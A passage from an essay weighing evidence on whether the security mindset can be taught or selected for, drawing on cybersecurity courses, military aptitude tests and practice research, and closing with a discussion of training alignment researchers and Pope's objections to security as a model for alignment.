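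In December 2017, 18 students presented ten game projects. Ten members of the university's security response team each tested one, and nine of them rated its educational value as high. Visitors to an open day played the games 41 times and rated them high or huge 32 times. These ratings of the games don't show whether the students had become better at adversarial thinking. The testers may also have been lenient because the students were in the room.

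After a semester of designing puzzles, many of the games' designers still misjudged how a puzzle would look to someone who didn't know the answer. They had to announce how long each game would take, and the announced times averaged 30 minutes. Six of the ten testers took longer than announced, by 20 minutes on average, although they were security professionals.

*Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (Elder, Shu and colleagues, 2021) measured what students could do, but only at the end of the course. The graduate course, at North Carolina State University, followed a published checklist for web applications. One item limits failed login attempts on a single account to 100 an hour. For the final project, students had three hours to attack OpenMRS, a health-records application in active use, and found 191 separate vulnerabilities of 28 types.

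That is a lot of flaws, but the number depends on OpenMRS as well as on the course. Without a similar test at the start of term, or an untrained group attacking the same software, we can't tell how many the students would have found without the course. Elder and colleagues claimed only that the checklist "may have increased" the students' depth of understanding.

### Guessing where an opponent will attack

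In *Teaching Adversarial Thinking for Cybersecurity*, Hamman and Hopkinson (2016) objected that the usual definition of adversarial thinking, the ability to think like a hacker, was too simple to help teachers decide what students should learn. They divided the skill into technological capabilities, unconventional perspectives and strategic reasoning. The textbook *Invitation to Cybersecurity* uses the same division and claims that the strategic part "can be taught and acquired relatively easily". It teaches that part through game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose outcome depends on what others decide.

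The central idea is level-k reasoning, in which the obvious move is level 0, the best reply to it is level 1, the best reply to that is level 2, and so on. In rock paper scissors, the textbook treats rock as level 0 because it comes first in the name and players' hands are already in that position. Paper is then level 1 and scissors is level 2.

Katz, in *Adversarial Thinking*, described a class exercise that applies this to a data theft. A company collects customer data on an old mainframe that it can't secure, and clears the data off every weekend. An insider could steal one unit of data on Monday, two on Tuesday, and so on up to five on Friday. The student has 100 hours to divide among the five daily logs, and each hour adds one percentage point to the chance of catching a theft on that day. The company gains 10 points if it catches the thief and loses the value of that day's data if it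 doesn't.

The obvious day to steal is Friday, so an obvious defence is to spend every hour on Friday's log. An insider who expects this will strike earlier. The designers of the exercise had already asked 33 computer science undergraduates to play the insider, and none of them chose Monday or Friday. Tuesday attracted 36 percent, Wednesday 46 percent and Thursday 18 percent. The student's score is the company's average result against these 33 people:

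score = sum over days of a × [10d − v(1 − d)]

Here a is the share of attackers who chose the day, d is the chance of catching a theft that day, and v is the value of the data. If a student spends 20 hours on each day, Tuesday contributes 0.36 × (2 − 1.6) = 0.144, Wednesday contributes 0.46 × (2 − 2.4) = −0.184, and Thursday contributes 0.18 × (2 − 3.2) = −0.216. The total is −0.256. The teacher converts the totals to marks, with 0 for the worst possible plan and 100 for the best.

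The last column of this table gives the average gain of an insider who knew the plan and picked the best day, assuming that any gain to him is an equal loss to the company, and vice versa.

| Hours, Monday to Friday | Mark | Gain of an insider who knows the plan |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0, 0, 100 | 0 | 4.0 |
| 20, 20, 20, 20, 20 | 43 | 2.0 |
| 7, 14, 21, 27, 31 | 42 | 0.35 |
| 0, 30, 50, 20, 0 | 80 | 5.0 |
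| 0, 0, 100, 0, 0 | 100 | 5.0 |

A student who audits only Wednesday gets the perfect mark, even though this leaves an insider free to take everything on Friday. The third plan is close to the safest possible, since no day is much more attractive than any other, but it earns only 42. So the exercise rewards students for predicting what 33 particular people did. Such prediction is part of adversarial thinking, but it has little to do with what Yudkowsky calls the deep security mindset, because a good design shouldn't depend on guessing the attacker's move correctly.

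Katz gave the exercise before and after a module of five class sessions at Georgia Southern University in 2019. Sixteen of 19 students improved, which is very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 0.001), but he reported no comparison group. By the second test, the students had already seen the problem and had been taught this kind of reasoning, so some may have learned mainly to avoid Friday.

In *Improving the Cybersecurity of Cyber-Physical Systems Through Behavioral Game Theory*, Hamman (2016) likewise reported that basic game theory significantly improved students' strategic reasoning in a classroom experiment. In *Teaching Game Theory to Improve Adversarial Thinking*, Hamman, Hopkinson and colleagues suggested that the lessons may also make students more aware that security involves a human opponent. Katz's exercise can't detect such a change in what students notice unprompted, because its instructions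 mention the insider.

Students may also do some of this reasoning without any lessons. According to *Invitation to Cybersecurity*, defenders tend to start at level 0 because they concentrate on what they are protecting, while attackers tend to start at level 1 because they instinctively consider the other player. The choices of the 33 undergraduates fit this account, since all of them avoided the obvious day. If the textbook is right, a teacher can prompt some adversarial thinking just by having students play the attacker. Getting them to keep doing it when they return to defending is harder.

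### Asking how the parts connect

Threat modeling courses often teach STRIDE, a Microsoft method that sorts threats into spoofing, tampering, repudiation, information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. A thief who gave another customer's surname at a Toyota dealership to collect that customer's car would be spoofing. Students usually take each component of a system and consider which of the six threats could affect it.

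*Introducing Systems Thinking as a Framework for Teaching and Assessing Threat Modeling* (Joshi, Mukherjee and colleagues, 2024) argues that this method overlooks threats that arise between components. The flaw in the British bank's cash machines lay between two components, the PIN and the account number.

Joshi and colleagues studied a software engineering course at Purdue University. Teams of three or four students built a copy of NPM, an online library of shared JavaScript code, and had to persuade an imaginary customer that their version was secure. The autumn 2021 and spring 2023 classes learned only STRIDE. In autumn 2023 the teacher added a lecture on systems thinking, which covered distinctions, parts and wholes, relationships, and perspectives. The researchers picked five projects at random from each term, and two researchers marked each one from 0 to 3 on several criteria.

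| Average mark out of 3 | Autumn 2021 | Spring 2023 | Autumn 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| STRIDE: modelling the system | 2.85 | 2.60 | 3.00 |
| STRIDE: analysing threats | 2.49 | 2.40 | 2.74 |
| Systems thinking overall | 1.65 | 1.45 | 2.55 |
| Relationships only | 1.40 | 1.40 | 2.80 |
| Perspectives only | 2.40 | 1.60 | 2.40 |

The mark for relationships doubled, but the teacher had changed the assignment as well as the lessons. The new assignment asked students whether any risk in their system came from several components interacting, so a team that answered would get a better mark for discussing interactions. The password experiments showed how much difference a sentence in the instructions can make. The markers could also have recognised the autumn 2023 projects, because only those contained the new questions.

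The mark for perspectives, which includes considering different kinds of attacker, comes closest to measuring adversarial thinking. The students who had the extra lecture did no better on it than the 2021 class.

In the new assignment, teams also had to say whether they had found their interaction risk while working through STRIDE or "only just now". If most teams answered "only just now", the wording of the assignment probably helped them find the risk more than the lecture did. It would be fairer to compare teams by giving all of them the new questions and only half of them the lecture.

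### When software suggests the threats

The autumn 2023 teams also had the advantage of drawing their systems in ThreatModeler, a commercial program that works through a checklist to identify threats and recommends defences. The teacher warned that a team relying on the program's suggestions would end up with an insecure system. Students could also use large language models for their projects, including the threat model.

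Joshi and colleagues marked the finished documents, so a threat suggested by software could earn as much credit as one a student had noticed. One of the best autumn 2023 projects identified the risk "Weak Identity, Credential, and Access Management" and listed half a dozen sensible, standard defences. Nobody could tell from the list whether the team had thought of them, looked them up or accepted a suggestion.

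The arrival of language models doesn't seem to have raised the marks by itself. The spring 2023 class took the course shortly after ChatGPT was released and did slightly worse than the 2021 class. This is weak evidence, though, because there were only five projects from each term. By the autumn, the models were also better and students were more used to them.

An AI model that lists the threats changes which part of the security mindset a student practises. Given forty possible threats, she doesn't have to notice any herself, but she has to decide which ones matter. That could be good training in evaluating threats, and it resembles what she may later do at work. However, she may treat the list as complete. At the dealership, she might spend an hour ranking ways to steal a car and never think of the separated husband, because he wasn't on the list.

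Teachers could fairly easily test whether students get better at finding threats when they list them on their own before seeing an AI model's list. Half the class would do that, and the other half would start from the model's list. Some weeks later, everyone would review an unfamiliar system without help. Jensen and colleagues' think-aloud study didn't test this, because its students worked without AI assistants.

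### Two hours of training in New York

In *The Battle for New York*, Stevens, Votipka and colleagues tracked people at their jobs after a class. In 2017 they offered training to the staff of New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's computers. Twenty-five people, more than a third of the staff, completed the study. They averaged almost 15 years' experience in information technology and security, but none had ever applied a threat modeling framework.

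Each participant attended a one-hour class on a method called centre of gravity, which began as a nineteenth-century military idea. The class practised on the Galactic Empire from *Star Wars*, and each participant then spent up to an hour applying the method to their own job. The participant starts from an objective and finds the one asset on which everything else depends. For a security analyst, this might be the software that monitors the city's computers for intruders. The participant then works out what the asset does and what it needs to work, which in this case includes a sensor on every computer. Next, the participant asks what would make each of these requirements fail and who could take advantage of that. Some computers may have no sensor, for example, and an intruder could get in through one of them. The last step is to plan a defence, such as installing the missing sensors.

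On average, participants finished their analysis in under 37 minutes. Together they proposed 147 defences and considered about a third already adequately in place. Two of the organisation's leaders judged that 24 of the 25 plans would address the threats identified, though only 16 were detailed enough to carry out. One weak plan was to test a backup and adopt "better change control" and better procedures for undoing changes.

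After 30 days, 20 participants said that they used ideas from threat modeling in their daily routine, and 21 said that they had put at least one of their defences into practice, but they knew that the researchers hoped for these answers. A week after their individual sessions, six of them turned a wall of the main meeting room into a board of urgent priorities. The training didn't require this, so it is some evidence that people went on using what they had learned, and stronger evidence than their answers.

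Stevens and colleagues also examined the organisation's records for 120 days. During this time:

- The staff introduced a second login step for 80 accounts, and it stopped attempts from abroad to take over five accounts with special privileges.
- They installed 1,331 new sensors, which detected 541 attempted intrusions.
- They invited outside researchers to attack a public web service for a day, and the researchers found three unknown vulnerabilities.

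These are real improvements for only two hours of training. But they are improvements in the security of the city's computers, which isn't the same as the security mindset of the staff. Outsiders found the three vulnerabilities, and the sensors would have detected the intrusions no matter who had suggested installing sensors. A second login step is also standard advice, as Stevens and colleagues acknowledged.

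The participants seem to have already known about some of the problems. Three said that employees who moved to another part of the organisation often kept access to files they no longer needed. After the training, the organisation began checking everyone's access each month. The class may have given experienced people an occasion to raise such problems and their managers a list to act on. That would fit Maxwell's view that security often fails because nobody has a reason to fix it. To find out how much the method contributed, researchers would need a comparison group that spent two hours just telling their managers what worried them.

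### Build, break and fix

In build-break-fix contests, like the one from which Jensen and colleagues adapted their passcode task, each team has to write something that its opponents can't break. These contests test design as well as attack, so they are better than capture the flag for testing whether a course makes people build more securely.

Elder and colleagues summarise two studies of these contests by researchers at the University of Maryland. In 2016, Ruef and colleagues found that students who had taken an online cybersecurity course performed better than those who hadn't. A later study found that teams introduced vulnerabilities mainly because they lacked knowledge, but taking the course seemed to make no difference to whether they introduced any.

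These results may differ because the students who took the course were more able or more interested to begin with, which would make the advantage in the first study a selection effect. Or the course may have covered different flaws from the ones that mattered in the contest. The researchers suggested that students need experience with many types of vulnerability, which is close to Maxwell's idea that experts absorb patterns from many cases.

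Ruef and colleagues also reported that teams which had built successfully were significantly better at finding security bugs in other teams' programs. The teams built first and attacked afterwards, so practice at attacking during the contest can't explain why they had built well. The result therefore doesn't support the idea, which many courses rely on, that attacking teaches people to design. A more plausible explanation for the result is that a team that has just solved the problem knows where the difficult parts are and looks there in the other programs. Good programmers may also be better at both tasks.

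If anything, the result suggests that practice at building helps people to attack. To test whether practice at attacking helps people to build, researchers could randomly choose half of the teams to spend a month breaking programs while the others spent the same month writing ordinary ones. Every team would then build a new kind of system, and a separate group of experts would attack the results. If the teams that had practiced breaking programs built more secure systems, that would be good evidence that attack practice helps people design secure systems.

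### What the scores miss

A concept inventory is a multiple-choice test whose wrong answers reflect common misunderstandings. It is quick to mark and gives the same result whoever marks it. The New York study included a similar test of four questions about the method. After a month, only 13 of the 25 participants could pick out a "critical capability" and 17 a "critical requirement", yet their leaders had approved almost all of their plans. These people could evidently analyse their own systems without mastering the vocabulary. People can also understand a concept without applying it, as with the Bonn students who could explain hashing but still stored passwords in plain text.

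A graded threat model is closer to real work, but the mark depends heavily on what the rubric counts. At Purdue, the average for modelling the system was at least 2.6 out of 3 in every term, which left almost no room for a much better team to score higher. Such a rubric can't identify an exceptional student, though it may be good enough to detect a weak one. Like the security review, a graded threat model measures only what students notice when prompted.

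Self-reports are the easiest measure to collect. Participants in New York rated their own ability to identify threats 19 percent higher immediately after the training. A month later, only the rise in their confidence about mitigating threats was still statistically significant. Self-reports can overstate or understate the benefits of training. Two participants said the method wasn't useful, although both had used it to find critical vulnerabilities in their work that they had never considered.

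Counting flaws or successful attacks avoids some of these problems, since a vulnerability either can be exploited or can't. But unless graders weight flaws by importance, a student who finds thirty trivial flaws will score higher than one who finds the one design mistake that makes those thirty possible.

### How much teaching has been shown to do

The best-supported claim is that short courses improve performance on the kind of task they teach. Katz's students got better at the audit exercise, and experienced staff in New York produced usable plans after an hour's class. It is harder to say how much an average student would improve, because graduate students who take a software security course and teams that enter a contest are likely to be keener than most. Besides the usual selection effect, keen students may practise outside class, which makes even a genuine improvement hard to generalise.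 The Purdue results are less affected, because security was only one part of a general software engineering course.

There is much less evidence about unprompted noticing. The meeting-room wall in New York is encouraging, but none of these studies gave trained people a disguised task like the one in Bonn, or tested whether training with computers transferred to something like a hotel's procedure for lost keys. The New York staff applied the method to their own jobs, which is useful but doesn't show how they would do with an unfamiliar system. The longest follow-up was 120 days, and by then the researchers were measuring the city's defences rather than the people. No study followed ordinary students long enough to see whether any reached the level of the best professionals.

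Some of these gaps would be easy to close. In New York, the staff attended whichever of three class sessions suited their schedule. If the researchers had assigned people to the sessions at random and held the sessions two months apart, those still waiting would have served as a comparison group. A disguised task just before the second session would then have shown whether the people already trained looked for flaws more often than those still waiting.

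## Whether people can be selected for it

If courses can't bring most people to the level of the best, employers and programmes that train alignment researchers could look for people who already have the security mindset or would quickly acquire it. They would need a test that identifies such people. Armed forces have built several tests to choose recruits for computer security training. Some predict course grades fairly well, but nobody has shown that any of them measures the security mindset.

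### The Air Force Cyber Test

The test with the most published evidence is the Cyber Test. The US Air Force led its development. The developers interviewed 72 military computing specialists and drew up a list of twelve useful abilities (Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues, 2014, *Development of a Cyber/Information Technology Knowledge Test*). One was problem sensitivity, the "ability to tell when something is wrong or is likely to go wrong". A person can have it without being able to solve the problem, so it's close to what Schoenmakers and colleagues call monitoring.

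The specialists rated nearly all twelve abilities as very important, but the test's developers didn't try to measure problem sensitivity. The test had to take about 20 minutes, use multiple-choice questions, and predict something that the general military entrance exam didn't, so they concentrated on what applicants know about computers.

*Cyber Test Development* (Koch, Trippe and colleagues, 2018) gives a later plan for the test, with 30 percent of the questions on networks and telecommunications, 30 percent on computer operations, 25 percent on security and 15 percent on programming and web design. Computer operations includes knowing how to use a word processor. Some specialists suggested adding skills such as critical thinking, but Koch and colleagues left these skills out because they weren't specific to cyber jobs.

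A knowledge test may still reveal something about motivation. A recruit who understands networks before being taught about them probably enjoys the subject. *Validation of the Information/Communications Technology Literacy Test* (Trippe, Jose and colleagues, 2016) compared the test, now called the Cyber Test, to the entrance exam's questions about cars, which identify people who repair cars as a hobby.

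### How well the tests predict

The table gives correlations between test scores and results during training, where 0 means a test predicts nothing and 1 means it predicts perfectly. The older test in the fifth row measures reasoning, and its result comes from *Use of Technology-Enhanced Work Simulations for Cyber Assessment* (Coovert, Martin and colleagues, 2019). The Swedish result comes from *Validation of Cyber Test for Future Soldiers* (2022).

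| Test | Trainees | Outcome | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber Test | 1,127 in the US Air Force and Navy | Course grades | 0.37 |
| Cyber Test | 524 and 159 in two US Army jobs | Course grades | 0.41 and 0.46 |
| Cyber Test | 1,080 in the first Army job | Ratings by fellow trainees | 0.33 |
| Cyber Test | 168 in the second Army job | Ratings by fellow trainees | 0.15 (could be chance) |
| Electronic Data Processing Test | 113 in the US Air Force | Course grades | 0.44 |
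| Cyber Test for Future Soldiers | 27 Swedish conscripts | Course scores | 0.52 |

These predictions are useful. In the first Army job, 90 percent of trainees whose scores would have put them in the top two-fifths of applicants graduated without failing a course, compared with 70 percent of those whose scores would have put them in the bottom fifth.

The correlations would probably be higher among all applicants, because the armed forces had already turned away people with low scores on the general exam. After correcting for this, Trippe, Moriarty and colleagues estimated a correlation of 0.64 for the Cyber Test. But the general exam's verbal and mathematics score had a higher correlation, 0.73, and adding the Cyber Test to it raised the correlation by only about 0.02. Some results were weaker. Coovert and colleagues reported an average uncorrected correlation of 0.21 across a group of cyber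 jobs. They also described a sample of 112 Air Force trainees in which the Cyber Test didn't significantly improve on a general score.

The Swedish test looks better, but with only 27 conscripts the true correlation could be from about 0.2 to 0.75. The test's reasoning questions correlated with course scores at 0.61 and its knowledge questions at only 0.12, which fits poorly with the American theory that knowledge reveals motivation.

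All these studies stopped at the end of training. The Swedish article cites a 2019 study of performance at work, in which Dreibelbis compared the test results of 139 cybersecurity workers with their superiors' ratings. Conscientiousness correlated with the ratings at 0.30, problem-solving at 0.29 and error detection at 0.23, while technical knowledge had no significant correlation. A superior may not notice that somebody has prevented an attack, so even these ratings are an indirect measure of the security mindset.

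### The Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment

The University of Maryland's Cyber Aptitude and Talent Assessment (CATA) measures 15 abilities and traits but leaves out technical knowledge, which goes out of date. *Cyber Aptitude Assessment* (Waage and Morris, 2015) lists the planned tests, which include mentally folding paper, finding the rule behind sets of letters, and a balloon game that measures willingness to take risks.

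The University of Maryland's *Cyber Aptitude Test assesses & maps aptitude for cybersecurity roles* (2021) announced a commercial version that would identify people's "natural cognitive abilities". But a test score can't show whether an ability is natural, since people can practise puzzles. The university's *New cybersecurity aptitude assessment arises from research* also claims that American intelligence agencies and the Department of Defense have used the test successfully.

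The public evidence for CATA is thin. Coovert and colleagues wrote that a military working group had reviewed its validation study and found several flaws, so they advised caution about the results. The Swedish article compared four cyber aptitude tests in 2022 and found that only the Cyber Test had public evidence that its scores predicted performance on cyber tasks.

### Whether any test measures unprompted noticing

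Two parts of CATA come closest to measuring monitoring. One tests how well people spot information that doesn't fit the expected pattern (anomaly detection), and the other tests how well they pay attention for a long time (vigilance). The Swedish test has a part on finding errors, for example by spotting differences between pieces of code. This was the weakest part of the test's reasoning section, and scores on it were not significantly related to the section's total, partly because the questions were badly matched to the candidates' ability.

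None of the published descriptions mentions a question that tests whether candidates notice flaws unprompted. A candidate asked to compare two pieces of code knows there may be a difference. Anomaly detection would also miss many important flaws, such as the one at the Toyota dealership, which was in the usual procedure itself.

An employer could hide a test in the application process. Suppose each applicant receives a link to her file that ends in her applicant number. If applicant 418 changes the number to 417, she sees another applicant's file, which the employer has filled with invented details. Someone who reports the problem has noticed it without being asked to look for one. But an honest applicant might notice the number and decide not to try another, and the test would become useless as soon as somebody described it online.

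One hidden flaw is also a very unreliable test, because noticing it depends on whether the applicant was tired or in a hurry. Suppose a single hidden flaw has a reliability of 0.2, meaning that results on two such flaws would correlate at 0.2. The standard formula for the reliability of k similar tasks is kr/(1 + (k − 1)r), where r is the reliability of one. Ten hidden flaws would therefore have a reliability of 2/2.8, or about 0.71, which is respectable. But an applicant who has found two of them will start looking for a third, and from then on the test measures how well they notice flaws when prompted to look. The employer would do better to spread the flaws over several months of ordinary work.

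### Whether suspicious people do better

Cynical officers tended to do worse in cyber training, according to an Air Force study of 111 officers described by Coovert and colleagues. A cynical view of human nature correlated at −0.21 with average grades and −0.28 with finishing in the top tenth. Being a team player correlated with average grades at 0.33. The results for cynicism are the opposite of what someone selecting for temperament might expect if the security mindset is partly an expectation that people will misbehave.

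This result counts against hiring cynics, but the outcome measured was again success on a course. Wolff argued that courses reward students who meet expectations, and cynical officers may have been worse at that. They might still have been better at finding weaknesses in a system.

The Swedish article also cites a 2020 study by Strang, who found that military cybersecurity staff were more suspicious than other military personnel, and that those who had done the work longer were more suspicious still. The second finding suggests that the job makes people suspicious, but it could also be a selection effect if less suspicious people tend to leave.

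### How professional bug-finders learned

People who find security flaws for a living mostly describe learning from experience. For *Hackers vs. Testers* (2018), Votipka and colleagues interviewed 25 people, some software testers and others white-hat hackers, who look for flaws with the owner's permission. The two groups worked in similar ways but got different results. The paper attributes the difference largely to experience, because the hackers had met a wider variety of flaws. They had worked on many kinds of program, entered hacking competitions and read other people's bug reports, while the testers had mostly learned from their own company's software.

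This fits Maxwell's suggestion that experts absorb patterns from many cases. It also suggests that having testers study flaws from outside their company would be an easy improvement. But the hackers had chosen to spend a lot of time studying such flaws, so we can't tell whether a typical tester would become as good after seeing the same ones. The interviews were also about people whose job is to look for flaws, so we can learn little from them about whether people notice flaws unprompted.

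### How much practice explains

Psychologists have argued about a similar question for decades, mainly using evidence from music, chess and sport. Ericsson, Krampe and Tesch-Römer (1993) studied violin students in Berlin. By age 18, the best group had practised alone for about 7,400 hours on average, the good group for 5,300 and future music teachers for 3,400. The researchers concluded that differences in practice largely accounted for differences in performance, even among the best players.

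Macnamara, Hambrick and Oswald (2014) combined the results of many studies and got a much smaller figure. Deliberate practice, meaning structured activity designed to improve performance, explained about a quarter of the variation in performance in games, about a fifth in music and sport, and only about 1 percent in professions. Macnamara and Maitra (2019) repeated the violin study and found that practice explained about a quarter of the variation. The best players had practised no more than the good ones, although both groups had practised far more than the least accomplished.

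Ericsson and Harwell (2019) replied that the 2014 analysis had counted activities that were not deliberate practice, such as playing games with friends. When they used only studies that met their stricter definition, practice explained 29 percent of the variation, or 61 percent after correcting for unreliable measurements. The dispute is partly about what counts as practice and partly about how much to correct for measurement error. Neither side had figures for the security mindset. The closest is the figure for professions, but it came from few studies, and performance in a profession is hard to measure.

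Even if researchers agreed on what percentage of the differences in skill practice explains, that wouldn't settle whether people can learn the mindset, because the percentage depends on how much the amount of practice varies among the people studied. If every student at a music school had practised for exactly 8,000 hours, practice would explain none of the differences between them, even though none of them could play without it. A high percentage wouldn't prove that practice caused the differences either, since talented children may practise more because they enjoy doing well. Teachers need to know how much a person improves with a given amount of training, which requires an experiment.

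### Training and selection compared

The choice between training people and selecting them depends on how much training improves their skill and how well a test predicts it. As an invented example, suppose that skill is normally distributed and that a job needs someone at least 2.5 standard deviations above the average, a level only 0.6 percent of people reach.

With training alone, a course raises everyone's skill by half a standard deviation. People who started at least 2.0 standard deviations above the mean can now do the job, and they make up 2.3 percent of the population.

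**Selection alone.** A test correlates with skill at 0.4, and the employer takes the top tenth of scorers, who are at least 1.28 standard deviations above the average on the test. The calculation has three steps:

1. People with a given test score have an average skill of 0.4 times that score. Someone who only just gets in has an expected skill of 0.4 × 1.28, or 0.51.
2. Their actual skill varies around this with a standard deviation of √(1 − 0.4²), or 0.92. To be good enough for the job, the person who just got in has to be (2.5 − 0.51)/0.92, or about 2.17, of these standard deviations above expectation. The chance of that is 1.5 percent. For someone with a test score of 2 it is 3.2 percent, and for someone with a score of 3 it is 7.8 percent.
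3. Averaging over everyone in the top tenth gives 2.7 percent.

If the employer selects the top tenth and then trains them, those people need a starting skill of only 2.0. The chance rises to 5.2 percent for the person who barely qualified and averages about 8 percent across the selected group.

The next table shows the percentage of people who would be good enough at other values of the two numbers. Gains from training are in standard deviations, and when there is a test, the employer always takes the top tenth.

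| | No training | Gain of 0.25 | Gain of 0.5 | Gain of 0.75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No test | 0.6 | 1.2 | 2.3 | 4.0 |
| Correlation of 0.2 | 1.4 | 2.7 | 4.7 | 7.7 |
| Correlation of 0.4 | 2.7 | 4.8 | 8.2 | 13 |
| Correlation of 0.6 | 4.3 | 7.7 | 13 | 20 |

If training raises skill by 0.5 standard deviations, selection alone beats training alone only if the test's correlation is above about 0.34. That threshold falls to about 0.15 for a gain of 0.25 and rises to about 0.57 for a gain of 0.75. If training raised skill by a full standard deviation, 6.7 percent of people would be good enough. No test could match that by picking the top tenth, because even with a perfect test only 6.2 percent of those picked would be good enough.

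An employer who hired only the top hundredth of applicants could do better than one who hired the top tenth. With a correlation of 0.4, about 6 percent of those hired would be good enough without training. But the employer would need ten times as many applicants to fill the same number of places.

The methods also differ in how many good people they produce, which these percentages don't show. Among 1,000 applicants, about six are good enough at the start. Using the test to select 100 applicants keeps about three of those six. Training all 1,000 produces about 23 people who are good enough, while selecting 100 and training only those produces about eight. So an employer with 100 places should select first, but a country short of security experts would get nearly three times as many by training everyone, if it could afford to.

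Real tests could well have correlations near 0.4. The Swedish article cites a 1998 review by Schmidt and Hunter, who found that work samples were the best single predictor of job performance ratings, with a correlation of 0.54. Sackett and colleagues (2022) argued that such estimates were too high because researchers had corrected them too generously. They ranked structured interviews first, at 0.42.

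But those figures are for ordinary measures of job performance. If a test correlates at 0.4 with course grades, and grades correlate at 0.5 with the security mindset, the test's correlation with the mindset might be only 0.4 × 0.5, or 0.2. Selection alone would then give 1.4 percent, and training with a gain of 0.5 would do much better. We don't know the gain from training either, because no course has measured it on this scale.

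The example also assumes that training helps everyone equally. Selecting people first is more valuable if training mainly helps those who are already good, as Yudkowsky seems to think, and less valuable if beginners gain most. At a correlation of 0.4, even selection and training together fail more than 90 percent of the time, so an employer who needs this level of skill should test people again after training them.

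### Who gets through

Selection can also go wrong in ways a correlation doesn't reveal. The first is that interviews favour confident talkers. A candidate who quickly lists a dozen ways to attack a bank sounds impressive, even if none of them would work. This is the hiring mistake Coral feared. It helps to ask every candidate the same questions and score the answers against a fixed standard. It would be better still for candidates to write down their attacks and rank them by importance, and for experts to mark the answers without meeting them.

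Selectors may also prefer people who resemble them. Waage and Morris proposed a five-day selection course for the US Army, in which candidates would build tools from popsicle sticks or electronics, compete in a short hacking contest while sleep-deprived, and face a final board that included senior cyber officers. The course would reveal more than a multiple-choice test, but the board would have to judge who belongs in the profession, and officers who learned by breaking into systems might overlook a quiet person who notices flaws in paperwork.

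The third risk is that a test will reject people who never had the chance to practise. In the pilot study of the Cyber Test, recruits who had built or repaired computers tended to know more of the answers. *What makes Air Force cyber warfare training hard* lists earlier experience with the material among the factors related to success in training, so a test that rewards experience may predict grades well but still reject people who would catch up. Waage and Morris wanted recruiters to visit robotics competitions and workshops for hobbyists, which would similarly miss teenagers whose schools have no robotics team.

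Among more than 50,000 applicants to the armed forces, men scored 0.44 standard deviations higher than women on the Cyber Test. If both sexes' scores follow bell curves of the same width, a pass mark that admits 10 percent of men would admit about 4 percent of women. The gap was about half as large as on the older electronics test, but larger than on the general verbal and mathematics score. These figures can't show how much of the gap comes from unequal experience.

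An employer could reduce this problem by teaching before testing. All applicants would spend a few weeks studying real flaws, then review a system none of them had seen. Those who had never built a computer would at least have met the basic ideas. Some applicants can't take a few weeks off work, though, so the employer would need to pay them.

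## Training or selecting alignment researchers

Alignment researchers are harder to evaluate than network defenders, whom an employer can watch at work, because they have to judge plans for AI systems that nobody has built yet. Yudkowsky thinks almost none of them are good at this. MIRI's *AGI Ruin*, which he wrote in 2022, lists his reasons for expecting advanced AI to kill everyone. In it he complains that other people notice fatal difficulties only after he persuades them that the difficulties exist. He calls the ability to notice such difficulties unaided an "opaque piece of cognitive machinery" and writes, "I do not know how to train it into others." He thinks it is probably related to the security mindset.

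Not knowing how to teach something doesn't show that nobody can. Still, this is better evidence than he offered in the 2017 dialogues, because he says he tried very hard to replace himself before his health got worse. He doesn't say whom he taught or how, so we can't tell whether the problem was the pupils or the teaching.

He writes that reading his list can't make someone a core alignment researcher, because that takes the ability to write it from scratch without prompting. Nobody else published such a list during the years when he was busy with other things, and he counts this as evidence that people with that ability are scarce. But people who had seen the same problems may not have wanted to write them up, and he concedes that some may have been unable to. Publishing the list also made it hard to test for this ability again, because anyone who has read it can no longer show that they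 would have found those difficulties alone. A tester would need new difficulties, and experts who agreed that they were real.

Yudkowsky is almost as pessimistic about selection. He warns against paying millions to celebrated geniuses from other fields, because they earned their reputations in fields with quick, clear results and may do worse without them. He adds that funders can't tell good alignment work from bad without his close supervision. If he is right, only he could check whether a selection test worked.

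A version of the essay that MIRI dates to May 2025 shortens this part and omits the remark about training without retracting it. The new version still includes the complaint that the field can't recognise real progress.

### People who say they learned it

Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied that the training shouldn't be that hard, especially compared with the problem the trainees would then have to solve. He said that he himself once had no security mindset at all, and he thought Yudkowsky's examples over the years had given him some, along with some ability to recognise lethal problems that others were missing. If he is right, Yudkowsky had already taught at least one person some security mindset, despite saying he didn't know how.

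This is one man's memory of his own improvement, and he chose to follow Yudkowsky's writing for years, so he isn't an average student. He also learned from Yudkowsky, who wants researchers to manage without his help. A better test would be whether he now finds difficulties that Yudkowsky has never raised. But the example counts against the idea that people either have the mindset from the start or never get it, and it fits Maxwell's suggestion that experts absorb patterns from many cases. Mowshowitz wanted to know how many people with the ability Yudkowsky knew, and whether any had acquired it over time. The answers would be more informative than either man's impression.

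Another person in the same discussion had believed for years that the security mindset was fairly easy and that people who couldn't manage any of it were probably lazy, but then remembered learning it at an internship many years earlier. The teachers explained convincingly why an algorithm was hard to break, then broke it, for example by assuming that the attacker had access to the hardware. The interns had to break things themselves, starting by brainstorming all the ways they might do it. They also heard about an employee who always got into her car on the passenger side, as an example of how careful a person could be.

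The former intern guessed that nobody had failed, but thought the selectors had probably looked for promising people, because applicants needed a referral. So we can't tell from the story how much was due to teaching and how much to selection. Its most useful detail is that somebody with the mindset had forgotten learning it. The argument that the mindset is a rare disposition relied partly on skilled people remembering that they had the habit before anyone taught them, but some of them may also have forgotten being taught.

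### Whether security is the right model

Before training or selecting researchers for the security mindset, we should ask whether alignment needs it. Quintin Pope, an alignment researcher, argued in *My Objections to "We're All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"* (2023) that computer security is a poor guide to alignment. If he is right, a programme that selects for the mindset may pick the wrong people.

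Pope first argues that neural networks tolerate changes that would ruin a secure system. Swapping two nearby layers of a language model does little harm, whereas swapping two steps of a cryptographic protocol usually produces nonsense or a serious flaw. For example, a salt is nearly useless if the programmer adds it after hashing the password instead of before. Engineers can also double a model's size without adjusting anything else, and it will often work fine. Someone with instincts from security would expect such changes to be disastrous. Pope also points out that learning theorists once had good theoretical reasons to think deep learning couldn't work, but experiments proved them wrong.

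Pope's second argument is that a researcher who trains an AI to have good values usually has no opponent. If a security product blocks 99 percent of new attacks, attackers will soon switch to the other 1 percent. But a training method that produces good values 99 percent of the time doesn't get worse once people use it, so he considers it very close to a full solution. He accepts that some users will attack a finished model, and that a misaligned AI would be an adversary if anyone built one, but he wants researchers to avoid building one.

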